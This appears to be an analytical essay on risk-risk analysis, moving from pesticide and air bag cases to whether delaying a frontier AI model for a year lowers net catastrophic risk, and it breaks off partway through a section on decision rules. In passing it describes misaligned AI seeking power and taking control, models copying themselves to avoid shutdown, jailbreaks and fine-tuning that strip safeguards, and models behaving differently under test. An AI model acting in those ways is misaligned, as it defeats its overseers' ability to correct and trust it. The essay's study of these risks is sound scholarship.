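# The limits of risk-risk analysis for AI under deep uncertainty, irreversibility and strategic adversaries

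## Risk-risk analysis and the cases it was built for

Risk-risk analysis is a method for judging a protective policy by comparing the risk it reduces with the risks it creates or increases. Some authors call it risk-tradeoff analysis. Doctors make a similar comparison when they weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects, and in the 1980s and 1990s economists and lawyers extended the idea to the regulation of health, safety and the environment. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, gave the method its vocabulary and applied it to case studies ranging from drinking water to elderly drivers.

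Those early cases dealt with frequent, countable harms that did not change in response to a regulator's attention. People now make the same kind of argument about artificial intelligence (AI). A government that slows the development of the most capable AI systems may lower one danger and raise others, for instance by letting a less careful country get ahead. But these dangers are speculative, some would be permanent, and their size depends on how rivals, attackers and perhaps the AI systems themselves respond. Whether risk-risk analysis helps with AI depends a good deal on why it helped with pesticides.

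### Target risks and countervailing risks

The target risk is the risk that policymakers want to reduce. A countervailing risk is one that the measure against the target risk creates or makes worse. Tradeoffs between the two fall into four kinds, depending on whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. Esty sets out these four kinds in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a 1996 review of the book.

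Graham and Wiener call it a risk offset when the new harm is of the same type and falls on the same people. American fuel-economy rules are an example. They make each mile cheaper, so people drive more, and they raise the price of new cars, so people keep their older, less efficient ones for longer. Both responses reduce the fuel saving. A risk substitution is a different harm to the same people. For example, a water company that uses less chlorine lowers its customers' cancer risk but exposes them to water-borne disease. In a risk transfer, the same type of harm falls on different people, as when a well-organised neighbourhood blocks an incinerator and the builder puts it next to a community with less political influence.

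In a risk transformation, both the type of harm and the people who bear it change. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, gives the example of cleaning up toxic waste sites, which protects neighbours from contamination but exposes workers to injuries on the job. He cautions that those workers would have faced some risk in any other job, so only the difference counts as a countervailing risk. The same caution applies to much of this kind of accounting.

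Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, restates the 1995 method as three steps: confront, compare and innovate. Confronting means looking for all the important consequences of each option, including the welcome ones. Comparing means weighing the risks against one another on seven attributes: probability, severity, the population exposed, the uncertainty of the estimates, the type of impact, its timing, and its distribution, meaning whether the burden falls fairly. Innovating means looking for a "risk-superior move", an option that reduces both the target risk and the countervailing risks.

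No formula turns the seven attributes into one score, and Wiener describes the weighing as an exercise in judgment. He does state the aim as a sort of optimisation, in which the regulator should make the reduction in target risk, minus the increase in countervailing risk, as large as possible while keeping down the combined cost of studying side effects and of the side effects left unstudied. Because every policy has endless knock-on effects, at some point another round of analysis costs more than the likely improvement in the decision is worth.

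Regulators miss countervailing risks because the side effects fall outside their agency's remit and the people harmed are scattered or have nobody speaking for them. In the 1990s, many American environmentalists suspected that arguments about such tradeoffs were a covert way to deregulate, and some bills in Congress gave them grounds for suspicion. Wiener himself thought that risk regulation over the previous three decades had almost surely helped more than it had hurt, and that it could do better still.

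### Pesticide residues

Pesticide residues on food may cause cancer, so a ban removes a cancer risk. The ban's overall effect on health depends on how large that risk was and what people eat afterwards.

In *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation* (Resources, 1991), Maureen Cropper, William Evans and Paul Portney studied 245 decisions the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made between 1975 and 1989 on whether to keep allowing one of nineteen cancer-causing pesticides on a particular food crop. The agency cancelled 39 percent of these uses. It estimated lifetime cancer risk by taking the relation between dose and risk from animal tests, extrapolating it to humans, and multiplying it by estimated human exposure. For half of the crops, the estimated added lifetime risk to a consumer was 23 in a billion or less. In a population of 254 million, 23 in a billion is about six cancers over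 a lifetime. The estimated risk to people who mixed and sprayed the pesticides was much higher, at up to 1 in 100,000 for half of the crops and 1 in 10 for the riskiest use, spot fumigation with ethylene dibromide.

Reducing this small consumer risk can have many side effects. Gray and Hammitt (2000), in *Risk/Risk Trade‐offs in Pesticide Regulation*, analysed a ban on two large families of insecticides, the organophosphates and the carbamates. Farmers would switch to other pesticides, some acutely toxic to farmworkers and some carcinogenic. Pests might multiply, and plants under attack may make more of their own natural toxins. Fruit and vegetables would cost more, and farmers and shoppers would lose income, which also affects mortality.

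Cash, Sunding and colleagues (2003), in *Indirect Effects of Pesticide Regulation and the Food Quality Protection Act*, quantify the last of these. A ban cuts supply and raises prices, so shoppers buy less fresh produce and some fall ill as a result. Cash combined data on the diets of more than 18,000 people with earlier findings on how shoppers respond to prices, and simulated a 1 percent rise in the price of all fruit and vegetables in the United States. On average over 100,000 runs, the price rise led to 6,903 more cases of coronary heart disease and 3,022 more strokes. To offset these 9,925 cases, a ban would have to prevent one cancer for every 25,580 people, almost four times the average risk from the pesticide uses that the EPA banned between 1975 and 1989.

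A 1 percent price rise on all produce is large, which weakens the apparent case against the bans. The same article cites other researchers' estimates of how a total ban on organophosphates in Californian farming would affect prices. Broccoli would go up by 16 percent, because growers have no other insecticide against the cabbage maggot. No other fruit, vegetable or nut on the list would go up by as much as 0.6 percent, and fresh tomatoes would go up by 0.03 percent. Suppose that the average rise is a third of one percent and that illness rises in proportion. The ban would then cause about 3,300 cases and break even if it prevented one cancer per 77,000 people or so, which is not very far from the average risk of the uses that the EPA did ban (roughly 1 in 100,000). Whether a ban does more good than harm can therefore depend on the crop, and Cash and colleagues accept that their totals do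 not apply directly to most single bans.

The health side of the sum has moved around as well. For Quebec, *Human health risk assessment on the consumption of fruits and vegetables* (2017) put the total lifetime cancer risk from residues at 3.3 in 10,000, and estimated that the produce prevents at least 88 cancers for each one that the residues cause. That ratio requires fruit and vegetables to prevent cancer. Key (2010), in *Fruit and vegetables and cancer risk*, looked back over thirty years of research and found no protective effect firmly established. (Cash's figures are for heart disease and stroke, so Key's doubts leave them alone.)

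Other evidence suggests that the early analysts underestimated the target risk. The systematic review *Dietary pesticide exposure and non-communicable diseases and mortality* includes a 2022 study by Sandoval-Insausti and colleagues, who separated low-residue from high-residue produce. People who ate four or more servings of low-residue produce a day had a 36 percent lower risk of death than people who ate less than one. The researchers found no clear link between high-residue produce and mortality. This is far from proof, because people who choose different foods also differ in other ways, but if residues do cancel the benefit of the food, Cash's calculation needs redoing. In a review of organophosphates, Hertz-Picciotto and colleagues also find compelling evidence that exposure to low levels before birth puts children at risk of cognitive and behavioural deficits, which a count of cancers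 leaves out.

Gray and Hammitt concede that they cannot estimate a net risk for the ban they studied, so pesticides are a less clear success for the method than some people claim. The comparison did help regulators decide what to examine, and it supported selective rules over sweeping ones. A committee of the National Academies compared several policies for 28 compounds. One policy, which withdrew permission for the high-risk pesticides and left the low-risk ones alone, gave up only 2 percent of the risk reduction that a more sweeping policy would have achieved, and it revoked 1,500 fewer food tolerances (legal limits for residues on a food).

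Congress put a limited form of risk-risk comparison into the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. *The Consequences of Consensus* (Cross, 1997) explains that the Act's legislative history treats a lifetime cancer risk of up to one in a million as acceptable. The EPA may allow a higher risk from a pesticide that protects consumers from a greater risk, such as a fungicide that keeps a carcinogenic mould toxin off the crop, but the lifetime risk may be no more than double the usual limit.

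### Air bags

The car air bag allows a more direct comparison, since the benefit and the harm are both measured in crash deaths. Wiener gives the figures that the American road-safety regulator published in 1997. Since their introduction in the 1980s, driver-side bags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 lives saved for each one lost. Passenger-side bags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about five lives saved for each one lost.

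The passenger bag still saved 132 more lives than it took, but it was saving adults and killing children. Graham and Wiener call this a risk transfer, because the bag shifted the risk of dying in a crash from one group to another. Hardly anyone would judge the bag by the total alone, which is why distribution is one of the seven attributes.

Graham and Wiener draw such a choice as a curve, the risk protection frontier, adapted from a standard diagram in economics. One axis measures protection against the target risk and the other measures protection against the countervailing risk. The curve joins the best combinations that society can reach with the means it has. The original air bag is at point A, with a lot of protection for adults and little for children. Weakening or disconnecting the bag moves society along the same curve to point B, where fewer children die but the bag saves fewer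 adults. A bag that adjusts to the person in the seat would be at point C, on a new curve further out, where both groups do better than before.

Regulators and engineers chose C, and Wiener uses the episode as his example of a risk-superior move. Rules put children in the rear seat, which is safer anyway, and manufacturers introduced airbags that adjust how they deploy to suit the occupant. Once someone had noticed who was dying and where they were sitting, moving children to the rear seat required no new technology.

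### Why the comparison was possible

Analysts could do these sums, well for air bags and roughly for pesticides, partly because the events repeated. By 1997 there had been enough crashes to count the lives saved and lost on each side of the car. The EPA had made enough similar decisions for Cropper and her colleagues to fit a statistical model to them. They found, for example, that each extra $1 million in growers' first-year losses lowered the chance of a ban by one percentage point.

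Repetition also made it possible to estimate the probabilities. The cancer figures are less reliable than the crash figures because they rest on animal tests and deliberately cautious assumptions. Still, toxicologists who disagree about a pesticide can usually say which step they disagree about and what further data would help.

These analyses also relied heavily on a shared unit, which for air bags was deaths. For pesticides, the analyst has to compare cancers with strokes and with farmers' incomes, and can do so by converting them all to money. Resources reported that the EPA's decisions on people who apply pesticides implied a price of $35 million for lowering the cancer risk of each of 10,000 workers by 1 in 10,000, which comes to one expected death avoided. Having a price lets people argue about whether it is too high, and the authors thought that other policies could prevent cancers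 at far lower cost.

Mistakes in these cases could be corrected. The EPA can lift a ban that turns out badly. The deaths of the 32 children were irreversible, but the design fault became apparent while the toll was still in the dozens, and engineers could fix it. Wiener himself makes an exception for catastrophes that might end civilisation, where nobody can wait to learn from experience.

The last condition is that the hazard did not react to the rule. An organophosphate molecule does not become more toxic because the EPA has published a standard. People did react, as when drivers with efficient cars drove further and shoppers bought fewer vegetables, and most of the countervailing risks in the classic cases come from adjustments of this sort. But these people were responding to prices and convenience, in ways an economist can estimate from past behaviour, and none of them was trying to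 defeat the rule. Neither case involves a strategic adversary, who watches a precaution and changes behaviour to defeat or exploit it. Drug approval, where regulators weigh the harm of bad medicines against the harm of late ones, also meets most of the five conditions.

### Delaying an AI model by one year

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to hold back a more capable frontier AI model for one year. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The target risk is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The delay reduces this risk only if somebody uses the year well, for example by testing the model or improving the methods that shape its goals.

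A year's delay creates at least three countervailing risks. A rival company or country that does not wait may take the lead. If its model is misaligned, the delay has produced a risk offset, in which the same people face the same danger from a different builder. People who would have benefited from the model must also go without it. Some of them may have diseases it could have helped to treat, and for them the delay is a risk substitution. Finally, power may concentrate in the hands of a rival that pulls ahead or of whoever enforces the delay.

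Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, show how enforcement could have that effect. They consider computing power an unusually good means of governing AI development because large clusters of chips are hard to hide, governments can deny people access to them, their power is easy to measure, and very few firms make the chips. Possible measures include compulsory reports on large training runs, physical limits on how many chips a developer can link together, and requirements that several parties agree before a risky run goes ahead. The authors disagree among themselves about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable, and they warn of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and centralised power. They propose safeguards such as exempting small-scale computing and using privacy-preserving technology,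 which amounts to looking for what risk-risk analysis calls a risk-superior move.

The one-year delay fits the vocabulary of risk-risk analysis fairly easily, but its risks are harder to quantify. There is no series of earlier one-year delays to count, and the size of a rival's lead depends on what the rival does when it learns of the delay.

### When the remedy for misalignment helps the misuser

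Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that work on misalignment can itself create a countervailing risk, in addition to those that come from rivals and enforcers. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive ability. A misaligned AGI might seek power, since power is useful for almost any goal, and might eventually take control away from humanity. An aligned AGI does what its operators want, which gives them the same power, and some of them may have terrible aims. Misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm, requires a system that people can steer, because nobody can carry out a long and elaborate plan with a system that doesn't reliably follow instructions.

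Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the view, held by some philosophers, that this conflict follows from the meaning of alignment. They argue that an AI system is always aligned with some group, and if that group includes every being whose interests count morally, there is no one left whose interests the system would ignore. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might have enough of it to prevent a takeover but too little to enable large-scale misuse, though the opposite is also possible. They therefore consider whether the two risks trade off to be an empirical question about the techniques developers use.

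One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Developers usually aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including someone who wants to spread a pathogen. Training for harmlessness is meant to stop the model from helping such a person, but users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a small amount of extra training can undo it. In another technique, representation engineering, researchers alter the model's internal activations to make it more honest, and they can use the same method to make it less so. Anyone with enough access to a model can use these techniques for their own goals. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a variant of the first technique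 where an AI model supplies the feedback, acknowledges that the method makes harmful systems easier to train.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a very capable AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. But many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them after the fact, and people can also repurpose such systems. This is an especially clear conflict, because the same property that protects against bad initial goals also lets people give the system bad goals later.

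The two authors call the matter speculative, and they examine only a handful of techniques in a fast-changing field. Their case also relies on developers' failure, so far, to make harmlessness training robust. Robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under hostile prompts, might weaken their case. They offer a plausible mechanism and a direction of effect, but no estimate of how much misuse a given improvement in alignment would cause. Cash, by contrast, could say that a ban must prevent one cancer per 25,580 people to break even.

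They also look for "uniform improvements," social measures that lower one of the two risks without raising the other. These are close to risk-superior moves. Their candidates include outside risk assessments before a model's release, clear liability for harm, and anything that reduces competitive pressure on developers. Other measures seem to involve a tradeoff. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) lets independent researchers study the model's safety and makes power less concentrated, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

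Their list of possible uniform improvements includes slowing down especially dangerous kinds of development, so the one-year delay might reduce both misalignment and misuse. That assumes the delay slows the race, which it may not do if it binds one developer but not its rivals. The effect also depends on how the developer spends the year. Making the model follow instructions more faithfully would lower the target risk but, if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right, raise the risk of misuse. Outside testing and tighter control over who can alter the model would be more likely to lower both risks.

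## Deep uncertainty and estimates of AI risk

To compare the risks of a one-year delay, a regulator needs some idea of how likely they are. Informed people put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from zero to near certainty, and they also disagree about how it would happen. Policy analysts call this deep uncertainty, which means that the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model that links actions to outcomes or the probabilities to put in it.

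### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they can't. An insurer with records of thousands of house fires faces risk in this sense, while the founder of a company that sells something nobody has sold before faces uncertainty. By 1997, air bag deaths were close to a pure case of risk.

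Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently even when the prize is the same. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If people can win a prize by betting on red or on black, most choose red, because they know its chance is one in three. If they can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow", because they know its chance is two in three. No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black, while the second implies the reverse, since yellow is in both bets and cancels out. Ellsberg called the missing information about probabilities "ambiguity".

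Ellsberg's gamblers at least know which colours are in the urn. Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, also considers cases where people cannot list the possible outcomes, and he calls it ignorance when they know neither the outcomes nor the probabilities. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 could not have put a probability on damage to the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of it. (Stirling uses "ambiguity" too, but for disputes over how to describe or value the outcomes.)

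Deep uncertainty about AI is partly ignorance of what harms are possible. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that society should rely more on insurance and on redress after the event. That may be sensible for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it is much less useful against a catastrophe that would also destroy the insurers.

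### Current estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions, in May and June 2026. One question concerned the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put this chance at 10 percent if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and at 2 percent if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant.

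Optimists and pessimists in that survey agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. This seems to favour delay, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But the gap between 10 and 2 percent is not an estimate of what a delay would achieve, since holding back one developer for a year might hardly change the general pace.

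*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates than the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which the median expert saw only a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in its Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts judged that, if organisations and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5 percent.

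Much of this difference comes from the definitions. Saeri and colleagues count more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as a catastrophe. The other definition uses a threshold of ten percent of humanity, or about 800 million people. A severe cyberattack could easily meet the first definition without coming close to the second. The researchers describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

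Other estimates concern extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists such shifting definitions of "doom" among the reasons the numbers are hard to compare. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the average estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. An analyst who takes the target risk from one of these surveys and the countervailing risk from another could be comparing different events.

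Older surveys showed the same disagreement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Wording does not seem to explain the median, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that three versions of the question produced a median of 5 percent and a fourth produced 10 percent.

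In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity in a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, AI experts gave a median 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction by then. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13 and 0.38 percent.

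### Whether discussion narrows the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute then tested whether the two camps would converge if they talked for long enough. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 with eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent over the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent.

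Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement apparently did not come from misunderstanding. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides.

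The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a median probability of 40 percent, and the sceptics 30 percent, to severe harm from AI in the next thousand years, including extinction, population collapse and very low well-being. But they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future at very different times, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. That disagreement about timing is a large part of the problem for a regulator considering a one-year delay.

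Some of the wider disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Newcomers can change their minds quickly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled 89 people at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and Kestin gave counterarguments. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, but none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, so this is evidence about persuasion more than about where informed opinion would settle.

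AI models are the one group whose answers are close together. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. He thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what humans have written, and 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Adding the models to a panel of experts would mostly count the same human opinions again.

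### One-off events and forecasting records

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and people disagree about what would count as similar. In the 2023 project, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that drove many large mammals to extinction. Both comparisons are relevant, but they lead to very different estimates.

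Waiting to see what happens would not help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and no catastrophe occurs. The first gave this outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second gave it 0.99, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. After a hundred independent cases without a catastrophe, the factor would be 1.1 to the power of 100, or nearly 14,000. Pesticides and air bags offered repeated cases of this kind, but the arrival of AI that surpasses humans happens only once.

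In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure sounds scientific although no data support it. These figures are degrees of belief rather than counted frequencies, and their quality depends on the arguments and evidence behind them. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found the case that misaligned systems would seek power "concerning but inconclusive". At that time the case relied more on conceptual arguments than on observed behaviour. Tests of newer models can add to the evidence, though a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

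Forecasting records can still show who has been right about intermediate developments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

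Over all 38 questions, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100. These results are not evidence that the experts are also right about catastrophe, but the record does support a narrower conclusion, that anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress should raise it. The increase could be large. Among superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when Hadshar and the institute's researchers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070.

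### The delay in numbers

Suppose the chance of catastrophe without the one-year delay is between 1 and 20 percent, a narrower range than in the 2023 survey. Suppose also that the delay would halve this risk but add between 2 and 9 percentage points of other catastrophic risk, for example from a reckless rival that takes the lead. All these numbers are invented, and for now every catastrophe counts as equally bad.

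If the original risk is p and the added risk is q, the delay removes p/2 and adds q, for a net benefit of p/2 − q. In the best case, p is 20 and q is 2, and the delay reduces risk by 10 − 2 = 8 points. In the worst case, p is 1 and q is 9, and the delay increases risk by 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 points. The analysis therefore does not show whether the delay helps or hurts.

The extremes may be too far apart, because the two risks probably move together. If advanced AI is very dangerous, a rival's version of it is dangerous too. Suppose that p and q are always either both high or both low. The range is then much narrower, from 1 point better (10 − 9) to 1.5 points worse (2 − 0.5), but it still includes zero.

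The calculation does show that people would need to find out whether p is more than twice q, the point at which the delay breaks even. If p is below 4 percent, the delay does harm for every value of q in the range, and if p is above 18 percent, it does good for every value. Of the two groups from 2023, the sceptics had a final median of 0.12 percent for p, which makes the delay a mistake, and the worried group had 20 percent, which makes it worthwhile. Each group could therefore do a decisive risk-risk analysis of its own, but they have no common analysis that the regulator could use.

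### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Counting all catastrophes as equal also hides the fact that some could be far worse than others. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) considered what happens when there is no limit to how bad the outcome could be. He proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss is infinite even if disaster is very unlikely. More exactly, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of consumption today to secure one more unit in the future. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

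One assumption is about utility, the value people get from what they consume. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to the poor than to the rich. Weitzman used a standard formula in which the value of an extra unit is consumption raised to the power −η, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit worth 100 times as much, and a hundredfold fall makes it worth 10,000 times as much. This value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

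The other assumption is about the tail of the probability distribution, which covers extreme outcomes. Weitzman supposed that people must estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, uncertainty about its width gives their forecast a "fat" tail, in which probability declines slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

A simplified version shows why the sum diverges. Suppose the probability of k successive tenfold falls in consumption is proportional to 1/k⁴. Going from one fall to two makes the outcome 16 times less likely, but makes an extra unit of consumption 100 times more valuable. Going from ten falls to eleven reduces the probability by only about a third, while the value again rises a hundredfold. Each term is larger than the last, so the total grows without limit. With a thin tail, such as that of a bell curve of known width, the probability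 eventually falls by more than a factor of 100 at each step, so the total is finite.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted the mathematics but thought the conditions were too special for the theorem to apply widely. It needs both a sufficiently fat tail and a utility function that puts no limit on how bad it is to lose everything. Such a function implies that society should pay almost any amount to remove a vanishingly small chance of ruin, and societies do not act like that. Nordhaus also stressed that people can change course if they learn of the danger early enough, which is less reassuring for a sudden AI catastrophe than for slow warming.

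Weitzman knew that the infinity was not literal. One can remove it by setting a minimum level of consumption, which amounts to putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation. But the answer then depends heavily on that value, which nobody can observe. In his reply, Nordhaus deals with the infinity better than with this dependence.

The theorem also supports delay less than it might seem to, because a rival's misaligned AI, or a war over who controls the technology, could have a fat tail as well. If both options have an infinite expected loss, the difference between them is undefined. If the losses are finite, their relative size can determine which option is better. With the numbers above, the delay is worthwhile throughout the range if the catastrophe it helps to prevent is more than 18 times as bad as the one it risks. It is harmful throughout the range if the catastrophe it risks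 is more than five times as bad as the one it helps to prevent.

### Acting on a probability anyway

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that the regulator must either delay the model or allow it, and that both choices imply a view about the odds. Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they assigned probabilities and maximised expected utility. In the example, a regulator who aims to minimise total risk and allows the model at once acts as if p were less than twice q. On this view, it would be better to say so openly, so that others could challenge the figure. Bayesians also regard the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn as mistakes.

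This is right about the need to choose, and refusing to give a number does not make the choice more neutral. It is harder to decide where the number should come from. Suppose the regulator takes p from the 2023 survey and sets q at 5.5, the middle of its range. With the median answer of 5 percent, the delay makes things 3 points worse. With the mean of 16.2 percent, it makes things 2.6 points better. The same survey answers therefore lead to opposite policies, depending on whether the regulator uses the median or the mean.

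A Bayesian could reply that the median has a better record, but that record is weak evidence about how to combine opinions on the year 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, on questions that were settled within three years. The regulator could also put a probability distribution over the whole range, but choosing the distribution raises the same problem. If all the values of p and q in the example are equally likely, the delay is a quarter of a point worse, and a slightly different distribution would reverse that result.

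Sometimes a decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below a threshold. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines one such threshold, the highest risk of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. Some decision rules, including maximin and minimax regret, do not require agreed probabilities. People who disagree about the probabilities may still agree about what to do. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' forecasts of AI extinction risk were about eight times the superforecasters'. Yet when Hadshar and her colleagues asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share.

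## Decision rules for choosing without agreed probabilities

A regulator can sometimes choose well without knowing any probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The one-year delay is harder to judge because it lowers the total risk of catastrophe for some plausible values and raises it for others. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and the rules give different answers.

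### One table, several answers

The invented ranges for the delay can illustrate the rules. Taking the extremes of each range gives four cases. AI is either dangerous, with a 20 percent risk without the delay, or safer, with a 1 percent risk. Rivals are either reckless, in which case the delay adds 9 percentage points of risk, or cautious, in which case it adds 2. As before, the delay halves the original risk. The table also shows each option's regret, which is its risk minus that of the better option in the same case.

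| Case | Risk if released (%) | Risk if delayed (%) | Regret of releasing | Regret of delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI, cautious rivals | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Dangerous AI, reckless rivals | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Safer AI, cautious rivals | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Safer AI, reckless rivals | 1 | 9.5 | 0 | 8.5 |

The most familiar rule is to maximise expected value. The regulator gives each case a weight, calculates the average risk of each option and picks the option with the lower average. With equal weights, release is slightly better, at 10.5 percent against 10.75 percent for delay. If the two dangerous cases share 75 percent of the weight, delay is better, at about 13.1 percent against 15.25 percent for release. Delay becomes the better option when the weight on dangerous AI passes roughly 53 percent. The rule assumes that somebody can supply and defend this weight.

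Maximin needs no weights. The regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst-case risk is 20 percent for release and 19 percent for delay, so the regulator delays. The rule ignores the case in which delay raises the risk from 1 percent to 9.5 percent.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise called maxmin expected utility. The regulator calculates each option's expected value under every probability distribution in a set, and judges the option by its lowest result. Suppose credible experts put the chance of dangerous AI between 25 and 75 percent, and all consider reckless and cautious rivals equally likely. Both options look worst at 75 percent, where delay has the lower risk, so the rule favours delay. If the highest credible figure were 50 percent, release would win, again by a quarter of a point. The choice therefore depends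 largely on which experts the regulator considers credible. Stewart (2024) points out in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the rule is equivalent to maximising expected value when the set contains a single distribution, and to maximin when it contains all of them.

Under minimax regret, the regulator chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Releasing the model has a maximum regret of 8 points and delaying it has one of 8.5, so the regulator releases it. Maximin also guards against bad outcomes, but applied to the same table it leads the regulator to delay.

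### Why the choice of rule is a value judgment

In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor listed ten conditions that a rule for choosing without probabilities might reasonably meet, and proved that no rule meets all of them. So the ten together cannot single out one rule as rational. Small changes to the table show what goes wrong with each rule.

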